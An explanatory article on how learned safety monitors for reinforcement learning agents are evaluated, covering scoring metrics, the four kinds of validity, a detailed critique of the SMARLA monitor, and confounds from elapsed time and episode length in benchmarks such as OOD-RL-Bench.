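# Threats to validity in evaluating learned safety monitors for reinforcement learning agents

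## What is a learned safety monitor, and what makes a test of one valid?

A learned safety monitor is a model, trained on data, that observes a reinforcement learning agent as it acts and scores how likely a safety violation is. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm so that, for example, a human driver or an emergency brake can take over. Engineers want such monitors because tests before release never cover every situation an agent may meet, and because formal proofs that a neural network behaves safely quickly become impractical to compute. Many published monitors perform well in evaluations, but most of those results come from a few simulated environments, often with one trained agent in each, so it is unclear what they establish about safety. Answering that question requires concepts from reinforcement learning and from the much older literature on experiments.

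### A car that learns to drive

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and after each action the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it collects, without showing it the right actions.

One example is a simulated car driving on a four-lane highway among fifty other vehicles, in an environment from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source environments for reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. In the version documented by EnvPool, a library for running many environments at once, the car observes the state as a table with one row per vehicle, showing whether the vehicle is present, where it is and how fast it is moving in each direction. The car then picks one of five *actions*: change lane to the left,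 change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The default rewards in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* are up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second, the full amount at 30), up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and −1 for a collision. They include no reward for keeping a distance from other vehicles.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. Here it lasts 40 seconds, with one decision per second, unless a crash ends it sooner. Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* trains a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate Q-values, to drive on a faster variant of this highway. Training takes 20,000 steps, or about 25 minutes on a laptop.

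The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots \mid s,a\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the action itself, $r_2$ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight; the tutorial sets it to 0.8. Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane behind a slow lorry, and ignore the reward rescaling that the default settings apply. If speeding up earns 0.5 on this step and causes a collision on the next, for a reward of −1, its Q-value is 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.3. If slowing down earns 0.1 on this step and on every later one, its Q-value is about 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, which is higher, so a well-trained agent slows down.

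Some monitors use Q-values as signs of danger, but Q-values track danger only loosely. A car driving at 20 metres per second in the left-hand lane receives no reward, so its Q-value is 0, yet it may be safe. A car that will drive two more steps at full speed in the right-hand lane and then crash has a higher Q-value, 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.64 = 0.26. Q-values are also less sensitive to later crashes, because at this discount factor the penalty for a crash ten steps away shrinks to about a tenth of its full size.

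### From score to alarm

The people who run a study decide what counts as a violation. In *SMARLA*, a monitor for agents that learn Q-values, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) call a state unsafe if it violates at least one stated safety requirement, and an episode unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. For the car, the requirement is not to hit another vehicle.

The same paper classifies monitors by the information they need. White-box monitors need the agent's internals (its network weights, reward function and training data), grey-box monitors need its inputs, outputs and training data, and black-box monitors need only its observable behaviour. The paper counts Q-values as observable behaviour, which is generous, because the call in the Foundation's tutorial that gets a trained car's next action does not return Q-values.

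Whatever its inputs, a monitor outputs a stream of scores. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, uses one score per time step, $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_{T-1}$, where a larger score means stronger evidence that something is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score reaches a threshold $\theta$, that is, where $z_t \geq \theta$. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), which studies monitors for perception systems such as pedestrian detectors, uses only the resulting decision, 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert. It describes a good monitor as one that makes the system safer without stopping it from doing its job.

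The threshold matters because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any step of an episode. If a safe car had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 40 steps, and the steps were independent, about a third of safe episodes would have at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real steps are far from independent, so the true figure would differ, but a small rate per step can still be a large rate per drive. Designers set thresholds in different ways. A classifier that outputs a probability often gets a threshold of 0.5 by convention. Mittag and colleagues set one detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to normal data held back from training. The monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) has a threshold that changes during the run.

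### Three families of monitor

*Classifiers* learn from episodes labelled safe or unsafe. SMARLA, for example, learns which patterns of Q-values tend to come before a violation. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for robots. It combines a visual detector, trained on successful and failed runs, with a predictor that forecasts where the robot's proposed action will lead, so that it can score the risk before the robot moves. Classifiers are trained directly on the outcome of interest, but they need failures to learn from, preferably many and of every kind, and failures are rare in a good agent and costly on a real machine.

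*Out-of-distribution detectors* do without failures. They learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. The simplest kind in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues measures how far the current reading $x_t$ lies from the average $\mu$ of the normal data, in units of their usual spread $\Sigma$ (leaving out a small stabilising term):

$$z_t=(x_t-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

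If the detector's only input were the car's speed, with a mean of 25 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2, a speed of 31 would score (6/2)² = 9. Other detectors compress the reading, reconstruct it, and use the reconstruction error as the score. These methods were developed mostly for image classification, where the classifier's output does not affect which image comes next. A driving agent's actions do affect what it observes next, and a fault may appear only in the transition between two states that each look ordinary. For example, a car that brakes hard on ice might slow only from 28 to 27 metres per second. Both speeds are normal, but hard braking should have slowed the car more. To catch this, a detector has to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as the score.

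The weakness of this whole family of monitors is that they detect unfamiliarity rather than danger. An empty road is harmless, even though it is unfamiliar to a car that trained in traffic. Tailgating at full speed is dangerous, but the car may have done it often in training.

*Uncertainty monitors* look for signs that the agent is uncertain about what to do. If a policy assigns probabilities to its actions, their entropy measures how spread out they are. A car that gives each of its five actions a 20% chance has an entropy of 2.3 bits, while one that puts 96% on a single action and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.3 bits. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor, FIPER, that raises an alarm only when the entropy of the generated actions is high and the observations are unfamiliar. Requiring both signs avoids false alarms on many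 successful runs that merely look unusual, and FIPER still predicted 91% of the failures. Raising an alarm on either sign alone makes sense when the priority is to catch every failure and warn early, for instance when a failure could injure someone.

Monitors that rely on uncertainty can also miss failures, because an agent can be confident and wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses this with a monitor called Sentinel, which detects erratic behaviour from changes in the policy's action distribution over time and uses a vision-language model (one that interprets images and text together) to detect when a robot steadily keeps doing something useless. Both of these works study generative robot policies, which usually learn from demonstrations rather than from reward, so applying their numbers to reinforcement learning agents requires some caution.

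The families overlap. SMARLA is a classifier, but it works from the agent's own estimates. Mittag and colleagues list disagreement among several prediction models as an out-of-distribution signal, but it also measures the uncertainty of those models, though not of the agent.

A *shield* works out which actions could break a formally stated rule and blocks them before the agent can carry them out, whereas a monitor only warns, without changing the agent's choice.

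### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor has watched the car for 100 episodes, of which 10 ended in a collision. That share, 10%, is the *base rate*. The table sorts these episodes by the highest score the monitor gave at any step.

| Highest score in the episode | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 5 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 1 | 28 |
| below 0.25 | 1 | 50 |
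| All episodes | 10 | 90 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor raises 20 alarms, 8 of them before a collision. *Recall*, the share of violations caught, is 8/10, or 80%. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are right, is 8/20, or 40%. The *false-positive rate*, the share of safe episodes that trigger an alarm, is 12/90, or 13%. Precision and the false-positive rate give very different impressions of the same 12 false alarms because precision divides by the number of alarms and the false-positive rate divides by the number of safe episodes. Precision also depends on the base rate of collisions. If only one episode in a hundred ended in a collision, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 6%.

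The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.40\times 0.80}{0.40+0.80}\approx 0.53$$

The same score for the safe class, counting the absence of an alarm as a prediction that the episode is safe, is 0.92. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the two scores, 0.73. *Weighted F1* weights each class's score by its number of episodes, which gives 0.88 here. The choice between them matters because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a macro F1 of 0.47 on these episodes but a weighted F1 of 0.85, only slightly below that of the monitor in the table.

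Each of these figures depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, recall falls to 50% and precision rises to 71%. At 0.25, recall reaches 90%, but 44% of safe episodes trigger a false alarm. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe episode scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If episodes in the same row count as ties, the pairs in which the unsafe episode scores higher, plus half the ties, total 783. The AUROC is therefore 783/900 = 0.87, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

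The table doesn't show how early an alarm comes. An alarm one step before the crash and an alarm twenty steps before it both count as a hit, although only the earlier one gives the car time to brake. Many studies therefore also report *lead time*, the number of steps between the alarm and the violation.

### Four kinds of validity

An AUROC of 0.87 on 100 episodes measures a monitor's performance on those episodes. Whether it supports a claim such as "this monitor detects danger" is a question of validity, which methodologists usually divide into four parts.

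*Internal validity* is whether the measured result is due to the cause the study names. Suppose all ten collisions happened in dense traffic and most of the safe episodes were on a nearly empty road. A program that only counted cars at the start of each episode might also reach 0.87. The study would then have measured how well the monitor recognizes traffic but reported the result as detection of danger.

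*Statistical conclusion validity* is the extent to which the amount and structure of the data support the inference. Ten collisions give only a rough estimate of recall. If the monitor catches 8 of them, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from 49% to 94% (Wilson's method). Counting each of the 40 steps in an episode as a separate test would make this interval misleadingly narrow, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

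*Construct validity* is how well a study's labels and scores measure the concept it claims to measure. For example, if a study labels an episode unsafe only if it ends in a collision, an episode in which a car narrowly misses a lorry at 30 metres per second is labelled safe, and an alarm just before the near miss counts as a false alarm.

*External validity* concerns whether results hold for agents, environments and conditions outside the test. In the Foundation's simulator, changing one line of configuration turns a four-lane highway into a two-lane one, and retraining from a different random seed can produce an agent that drives differently. Guerin and colleagues warn that the results from their own metrics apply to the particular model and domain tested, and that the same method is not guaranteed to do as well with another model or domain.

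The vocabulary comes from psychology and education. Of the problems here, construct validity was the first to get a careful treatment, in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They credit the idea to a subcommittee of the American Psychological Association's committee on psychological tests, on which Meehl sat with R. C. Challman. Psychologists had to show that a test of something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, measures it. Danger poses a similar problem, since a crash count leaves out near misses. Cronbach and Meehl also list four types of validity, but a different four: predictive, concurrent, content and construct, all of them properties of a test rather than of an experiment.

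The modern list goes back to *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, in which Campbell and Stanley checked 16 experimental designs against 12 common threats to valid inference. Dannels (2018), in *Research Design*, dates that work to 1963 and traces its development through Cook and Campbell (1979) to Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. By then the four kinds of validity formed two pairs. Statistical conclusion validity and internal validity both concern what happened inside the study. Construct and external validity both concern generalisation, which Shadish and colleagues describe as representation for constructs (what the study's operations stand for) and extrapolation for external validity (where else the result holds). Software engineers adopted the list, largely through the textbook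 *Experimentation in Software Engineering* by Claes Wohlin and colleagues, which is why papers on monitors so often have a section headed "Threats to validity".

Authors draw the boundaries in different places, however. Zolfagharian and colleagues sort the threats to their own study into internal, conclusion, reliability and external threats, with no category for construct validity. Under "conclusion" they discuss whether the monitor runs fast enough for real-time use. Dannels ties conclusion validity to the appropriate use of statistics and would be unlikely to put it there. They list the scarcity of unsafe episodes for training as an internal threat, though it could equally be a statistical one. The same ambiguity arises if a car's monitor has been exposed only to collisions with other vehicles, but the car could also skid off the road. One reader will object that "collision" is too narrow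 a stand-in for danger, which is a construct problem. Another will object that the result may not extend to a new kind of accident, which is an external one. Both are right, and testing the monitor on cars that skid would address both objections.

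## What does a typical evaluation do, and what does it report?

To evaluate a learned monitor, researchers typically train an agent in a simulator, record many of its episodes, label each episode safe or unsafe, train the monitor on some of them, and count its hits and false alarms on the rest. SMARLA, the classifier that works from Q-values, is a useful example of this design because its developers describe most of these steps in detail and give the counts behind their percentages. Zolfagharian and colleagues first tested it in two environments, in an August 2023 preprint, and added highway driving in a 2024 revision. *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025. The study's scores don't show how good the best monitors are today.

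### Three environments, one agent in each

In Cart-Pole, a cart moves left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the violation is the cart straying more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. In Mountain-Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb the hill on the right, and the violation is crossing the left border. Highway Driving is a three-lane version of the car on the highway. Its episodes last at most 30 steps, and the violation is a collision.

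Zolfagharian and colleagues trained one DQN agent in each environment for 70,000 to 90,000 steps. The agents were fairly competent. The Cart-Pole agent kept the pole upright for 193 of 200 steps on average, and the driving agent went 29 of 30 steps without a collision.

The monitors' training data came from running each agent from many different starting states. It contains 2,200 episodes in Cart-Pole (215 of them unsafe), 2,200 in Mountain-Car (279 unsafe) and 4,000 in Highway Driving (222 unsafe). The test used another 1,000 episodes from each agent. The share of unsafe episodes is nearly the same in training and test: 9.8% and 9.9% in Cart-Pole, 12.7% and 13.2% in Mountain-Car, and 5.6% and 5.9% in Highway Driving. This is expected because the same agent produced both sets in the same environment. The test therefore measures how well a monitor handles new episodes from the agent it was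 trained on.

### From Q-values to an alarm

SMARLA's only input is the list of Q-values that the agent computes in each state, one per action. It uses Q-values rather than the state itself because they are compact and because the monitor then works the same way whether the agent receives camera images or a table of speeds.

The first step is to sort the Q-values into buckets of width $d$. Each action $a$ in a state $s$ gets a bucket number,

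$$b(s,a)=\lceil Q(s,a)/d\rceil$$

where the brackets mean "round up". Two states count as the same *abstract state* if their bucket numbers match for every action. Mountain-Car has three actions, and its Q-values are negative because every step costs one point. Suppose the Q-values in one state are −62, −58 and −61, and $d$ is 5. Dividing by 5 and rounding up gives −12, −11 and −12. A state with Q-values of −64, −56 and −60.5 gives the same three numbers, so SMARLA treats the two states as identical. If the second Q-value were −54, its bucket would be −10 and the state would count as a different one.

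The formal definition assumes the Q-values of an optimal policy, but a DQN supplies only its own estimates, so the buckets depend on what one network has learned. The bucket widths, chosen after trying many, were 0.11 for Cart-Pole, 5 for Mountain-Car and 0.2 for the highway. With these widths, 424,962 recorded states in Cart-Pole become 1,659 abstract states, and 247,035 in Mountain-Car become 13,171. On the highway, 115,730 become 136, so the monitor has only 136 categories for all the traffic situations the car met.

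Next, SMARLA turns each episode into a row of zeros and ones, with one position per abstract state. A position is 1 if the agent visited that state and 0 if not. The row doesn't record the order or number of visits. Two cars that pass through the same abstract states therefore get identical rows, even if one enters the risky state early and recovers while the other enters it just before a crash.

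The authors then train a *random forest* to distinguish the rows of unsafe episodes from those of safe ones. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which classifies an episode using a series of yes-or-no questions such as "did the agent visit abstract state 57?" Each tree is trained on a different random resample of the episodes, and each question is chosen from a random selection of abstract states, so the trees differ. The share of trees that classify an episode as unsafe is the forest's estimate of the probability of a violation. The authors ruled out neural networks because they wanted a monitor light enough to run on a drone or a small robot, and they found the forest more accurate than single decision trees or a nearest-neighbour method.

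While the agent runs, SMARLA fills in the row step by step, and the forest computes a new estimate each time. The forest's training rows came from complete episodes, in which a zero means that the agent never visited the state. Early in a live episode, a zero may only mean that the agent has not visited the state yet.

The agent may also reach an abstract state that never occurred in training. A cautious system could stop the agent, but SMARLA ignores the new state and carries on. The stated reason is that the episodes contained only a few such states, but the paper gives no number. STARLA, a related tool that searches for failures before an agent goes into use, relies on the same kind of buckets. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) reports that STARLA encountered on average 8 new abstract states out of 93 in Mountain-Car, but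 209 out of 1,035 in Cart-Pole, about a fifth. STARLA's models were still accurate. Its bucket widths may differ from SMARLA's, so the fraction doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that new abstract states need not be rare.

In one highway episode, the car moves to the rightmost lane, where it earns extra reward, and speeds up to overtake. A slower vehicle then appears ahead. The monitor's estimated risk starts to rise at step 12 and passes 50% at step 14, and the episode ends in a collision. The authors picked this episode by hand, so it illustrates how a correct alarm comes about but is not evidence of how often one occurs.

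### What the confidence interval measures

SMARLA raises the alarm before the forest's estimate reaches 50%. At each step it computes a confidence interval around the estimate,

$$\bar{X}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average of the trees' predictions, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $m$ the number of trees. The alarm goes off when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe this as the conservative choice, on the grounds that the actual probability of a violation has a 97.5% chance of lying below the upper end.

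The formula does not support that reading. Suppose a forest has 100 trees and 44 of them vote "unsafe". The standard deviation of the votes is about 0.50, so the upper end of the interval is 0.44 + 1.96 × 0.50/10 ≈ 0.54, and the alarm goes off. If the forest has 1,000 trees and 440 vote "unsafe", with the same training episodes and the same danger, the estimate is still 44%, but the upper end is only 0.47 and there is no alarm. With enough trees, the interval shrinks to almost nothing, even if the forest was trained on a handful of crashes.

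The interval measures the forest's averaging error, which is how far the average of these trees may lie from the average of an infinitely large forest grown on the same episodes. It does not measure how far the forest's average lies from the true risk. That distance depends on how many unsafe episodes there were to learn from and how much information the buckets discard, and adding trees changes neither. Resampling the training episodes and refitting the entire forest each time would have estimated part of this uncertainty. Comparing the estimates with actual outcomes would also have tested the monitor's calibration. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 40% of the situations it scores at 40% should lead to a violation.

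Using the upper end of the interval amounts to setting a lower threshold. With 100 voting trees, the alarm goes off at 41 votes instead of 50, and with 1,000 trees, at 470 instead of 500. The Cart-Pole results fit this. SMARLA raised its alarms at step 41 on average with 11 false positives when it used the upper end, at step 49 with 2 when it used the forest's estimate, and at step 57 with none when it used the lower end. Low, middle and high thresholds on the estimate alone would show the same trade-off between earlier alarms and fewer false positives.

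The effective threshold remains unclear, though, because the paper doesn't give the number of trees. It also omits the factor 1.96 from the equation for the upper and lower ends. Without that factor, the upper end for 44 votes out of 100 is 0.49, which is too low for an alarm. The authors' online code should settle both points, but a reader cannot reconstruct the rule behind the main results from the paper alone.

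### The results

The table gives the results for the upper-end rule, with the simple zero-or-one rows.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe episodes | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Violations predicted | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False positives | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average lead time, in steps | 104.5 | 74 | 3 |
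| Shortest lead time, in steps | 67 | 57 | 1 |

In Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, SMARLA caught every violation, with a false-positive rate of about 1% or less. The number of violations was limited, but recall on further episodes from the same two agents is very probably above 95% (the 95% Wilson intervals start at 96% and 97%).

The highway result is much weaker. The monitor missed 19 of 59 collisions, and the 95% interval for its recall runs from 55% to 78%. It raised more false alarms than correct ones, even though its false-positive rate was only about 5%. The abstract describes all three case studies as accurate, with a low false-positive rate, but that is a fair account of only the first two. The 2023 preprint contained only those two, and a later version added the highway study.

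The zero-or-one rows were suspected of holding too little information for the highway, so they were replaced with rows that count the visits to each abstract state. The macro F1 score, which had levelled off at about 85%, then improved later in the episode, reaching 92% by step 20. But false positives under the upper-end rule also rose, from 46 to 67.

The lead times also differ more than the summary suggests. According to the SMARLA paper, the monitor predicts violations about halfway through an episode. In Cart-Pole, the alarm comes more than 100 steps before the violation on average, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. On the highway, about 45% of the episode remains, but these episodes last only about seven steps, so the car has three steps left, or one in the worst case. At the simulator's default of one decision per second, that would be three seconds and one second.

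These averages seem to include only the violations that the monitor caught. On the highway, the average alarm comes at step 3.6 when it is based on the lower end of the interval, and at step 4.0 when it is based on the upper end. The lower end cannot reach 50% before the upper end does, so the lower-end alarm cannot come first in any single episode. The lower-end rule probably misses some collisions that the upper-end rule catches late, and these are left out of its average. A monitor can therefore appear to warn earlier because it misses more of the cases in which warning is hard.

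The study does not compare SMARLA with any other monitor. The authors explain that many existing monitors need access to the agent's internals, work only on images or require a detailed model of the environment. Those are good reasons to leave those monitors out, but the study could have included simpler baselines, such as an alarm that goes off whenever the highest Q-value drops below a fixed level. This alarm would need only information that SMARLA already uses. If it did nearly as well, SMARLA's buckets and forest would add little.

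### The threats the authors name

The first internal threat that Zolfagharian and colleagues discuss is the bucket width, since a poor choice could spoil the predictions. They compared many widths and kept those that gave accurate and early predictions, which addresses the threat but makes it important to know which episodes they tuned on. The second threat is abstract states that never occurred in training. They address it with large training sets and leave the effect of retraining to future work. The third is the scarcity of unsafe episodes, for which they offer only a plan to collect more from the late stages of the agent's own training. An agent that is still learning follows a slightly different policy from the finished one, so these extra failures might differ from those of the finished agent.

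The monitor study discusses running time under the heading "conclusion threat" and reports that each prediction takes a few milliseconds, which has no bearing on whether the data support the inference. For STARLA, Zolfagharian used the same heading more conventionally, for the randomness of the search, and repeated the search several times to deal with it. The monitor study also has sources of randomness, such as the random seeds used to train the agent and grow the forest. Its threats section doesn't mention them, and the reported results come from one trained agent and one set of test episodes per environment.

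"Reliability threats" concern whether others can replicate the results. The authors used public environments and put their data and configurations online.

Under "external threats" they concede that three case studies may not be enough to generalise from. They used only three partly because the experiments took about four weeks on a single desktop computer. In mitigation, they point out that many other studies use the same three benchmarks. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't make a benchmark such as a cart on a track more similar to the machines that engineers would want to monitor.

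The SMARLA paper also says that the monitor should detect kinds of unsafe episode that were absent from its training set, provided that the patterns of Q-values that came before violations in training also come before later violations. The paper states this condition as an assumption, but its test cannot check it because each test set came from the same agent, environment and type of violation as the training set.

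The SMARLA paper has no heading for construct validity and doesn't discuss whether a cart crossing a line is a good stand-in for danger. It also doesn't list the use of a single agent per environment as a threat. According to the paper, SMARLA's predictions are designed not to depend on how well the agent has trained, but each monitor was trained and tested on one agent at one level of training.

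### Test designs in 2025 and 2026

Some newer evaluations add controls that the SMARLA study lacks. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They also took episodes in which nothing had gone wrong and scored the detectors as if a fault had begun partway through. A detector that responds only to faults should get an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. One of the eight got 0.81 because its scores differ between early and late steps even when there is no fault. The trial still covers only one environment, however.

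Other recent studies concern agents that learned from demonstrations or were built on language models, so their results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, but their designs could be used there too. For example, *TAIL-Safe* (2026) compares a monitor for a robot arm with three simpler ones, each chosen to show what a particular part of the design contributes. It also checks whether a monitor can guide the robot back to safety. One of the simpler monitors detected unsafe states almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987), but only 6.9% of its recovery attempts succeeded. The data come from 480 episodes of one task, picking up candy, so this study is narrower than SMARLA's.

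Several groups have tested on more varied agents or settings. Liu and colleagues evaluated their robot monitor on a range of policies, in simulation and on real machines. *ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) tested a monitor for language-model agents in driving and household tasks, and reported warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. That figure is its longest warning time, whereas the SMARLA study also gives the average and the shortest.

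*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests whether signals from an agent's policy predict collisions, using several agents that navigate buildings by following written instructions. The AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, depending on the agent and the signal. Several values were below 0.5, which means higher values of the signal went with a lower risk of collision. A researcher who tested only one of these agents could have concluded that high values of a signal indicate danger, even though the relationship is reversed in another agent.

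## What besides danger can raise a monitor's score?

If a signal correlates with danger in one agent and with safety in another, it may be tracking something else, such as time. A drive or a landing changes as it goes on, and faults and violations tend to occur in particular parts of it, so a score that merely rises with the step number can appear to detect danger. Another possibility is leakage, where training, tuning or testing uses information that would not be available when the monitor is in use.

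### A step counter as a fault detector

Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench partly to measure the effect of time. They trained one DQN agent for 210,000 steps to land the spacecraft in LunarLander and fitted eight out-of-distribution detectors to 30 fault-free runs of this agent. They then injected nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each. Runs last up to 500 steps, and every fault begins at step 166.

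Five faults alter the recorded observations after the flight: noise on the sensors, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and a delay of up to ten steps. The other four act during the flight, so the agent reacts to them. In one, an engine command sticks. In the other three, the craft moves further per step than it should, either from the onset, only when the main engine fires, or by an amount that builds up over 200 steps.

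A monitor's score can rise as a landing progresses, even without danger. This can inflate the AUROC when an evaluation compares scores before and after the onset at step 166. The AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen step after the onset scores higher than a randomly chosen step before it. A program that outputs the step number as its score would get a perfect 1.0 without observing the spacecraft. Real detectors don't usually count steps, but a craft standing on the ground produces different readings from one that is falling, whether or not anything is wrong.

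### Two controls for elapsed time

The benchmark's *null baseline* measures how much elapsed time alone can raise a detector's AUROC. It uses fault-free runs but labels every step from 166 onwards as faulty, then computes the AUROC as before. A step counter therefore gets 1.0 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly the craft's path diverges from the most similar path in the normal data, got 0.812 (95% interval 0.761 to 0.865). Two detectors had AUROCs below 0.5, which means their scores tend to fall during a normal run, so the raw comparison probably understates how well they detect faults.

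One could subtract the drift from the raw result:

$$\text{adjusted}=\text{raw}-\text{null}+0.5$$

The Lyapunov detector's adjusted score is 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589. The subtraction is crude, because a detector that separated faulty steps from normal ones perfectly would get an adjusted score of only 0.825 if its null AUROC were 0.675. Mittag and colleagues therefore use the adjusted score as a diagnostic and base their ranking on a different control.

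That control is the *matched-time comparison*, which pairs each faulty run with a clean run that has the same random seed and compares their scores from step 166 onwards. The AUROC is then the probability that a score from the faulty run is higher than a score from the clean one. Both sets contain the same step numbers, so the step counter has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The Lyapunov detector falls from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from time. PEDM, a detector that predicts the next state and uses the prediction error as its score, falls only from 0.935 to 0.874.

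The table gives the results for all eight detectors, averaged over the nine faults. Delay is the number of steps from the onset to the first alarm, out of a possible 334.

| What the detector measures | AUROC with no fault | Matched-time AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state (PEDM) | 0.68 | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics over recent steps | 0.64 | 0.839 | 49 |
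| Rarity of the current reading | 0.38 | 0.730 | 163 |
| Disagreement among prediction models | 0.67 | 0.720 | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.46 | 0.705 | 130 |
| Distance from the average reading | 0.66 | 0.649 | 109 |
| Divergence from similar paths (Lyapunov) | 0.81 | 0.539 | 262 |
| Accumulated deviation | 0.64 | 0.495 | 146 |

Comparing a faulty run with its clean twin at the same step controls for time but not for the situation. Once a fault acts on a live flight, the two runs diverge, and by step 400 one craft may be on the ground while the other is still hovering. A detector can then score well by responding to the hovering. The best detector for the stuck engine (0.919) measures only how rare the current readings are and ignores engine commands. Mittag and colleagues conclude that it detects the consequences of the fault rather than the fault itself.

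A high matched-time AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. PEDM ranks faulty steps best but takes 272 of the 334 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold is the highest score it gave to held-out normal data. Runs without an alarm count as the full 334 steps, so PEDM's average delay of 334.0 for the fault that acts only when the main engine fires means it practically never raised an alarm there. When the craft moved too far at every step, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and a delay of 297 steps, while the detector that uses statistics over recent steps had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 27. Delay is also an incomplete measure, because it is counted from the fault's onset and a detector that sounds all the time would have a delay of zero.

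Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their framework, not as a ranking of detectors. They note that the numbers come from one environment and one trained agent, and that the live faults need new code for each environment. They also stress that matching can be used to evaluate detectors but not as part of a working one, because it needs a fault-free twin of each run, which is available in a simulator but not on a road. Another limitation is that the faults always start at the same step. Starting them at random steps would reduce a step counter's advantage in the raw comparison but wouldn't remove it, because later steps would still be faulty more often than earlier ones.

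A deployed monitor can use a threshold that varies with the time step, so that it compares a score late in an episode with normal scores at the same point. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares several types of threshold. The monitor did best on one measure of accuracy with a time-varying threshold, while two more conservative types raised very few false alarms.

### When the length of a run gives away its outcome

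Time also distorts comparisons between whole runs. A robot that fails at a task often keeps trying until the time limit, while one that succeeds stops early. The length of the run then indicates the outcome, and any score that accumulates over the run reflects that length.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) shows how much recording length can affect a score. It tests three methods for finding defective recordings of a robot handling a bowl, where the defect is that the gripper lets go too early. Each method reached an AUROC of 1.000, but so did a measure of length alone. Cutting every recording to 324 steps, the length of the shortest successful one, lowered the length measure to 0.500 and the three methods to 0.761, 0.712 and 0.440. The gripper had already let go by step 324 in 91% of the defective recordings, so the cut removed the defect from only 9% of them.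 These methods select training data and don't monitor a running robot, but a monitor that averages or adds up its readings over a run would have the same problem.

So would a monitor that judges each run by its highest score, because a longer run gives it more chances to produce a high one. Suppose the scores are pure noise, independent at each step. If one run has $n$ steps and another has $m$, the highest of all $n+m$ scores is equally likely to come from any step, so the first run has the higher maximum with probability

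$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

When an episode's score is the highest score of any step, a monitor that outputs random noise tends to score longer episodes higher. If failures last 300 steps and successes 100, this useless monitor has an AUROC of 0.75. In highway driving the bias reverses, because a crash ends the episode early. If a crash episode lasted 7 steps and a safe drive 30, the AUROC would be 0.19.

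A monitor's score can also rise because runs continue after a failure, which gives late alarms time to count as hits. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* counts a failure as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of the failed run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which studies monitors for robots that follow written instructions, reports this measure separately from early detection, which requires an alarm no later than the failure. In its tests on a real robot, failed grasps happened after 4.7 seconds on average. For a grasp that failed at that time, an alarm at 10 seconds would be a hit by the first measure and a miss by the second.

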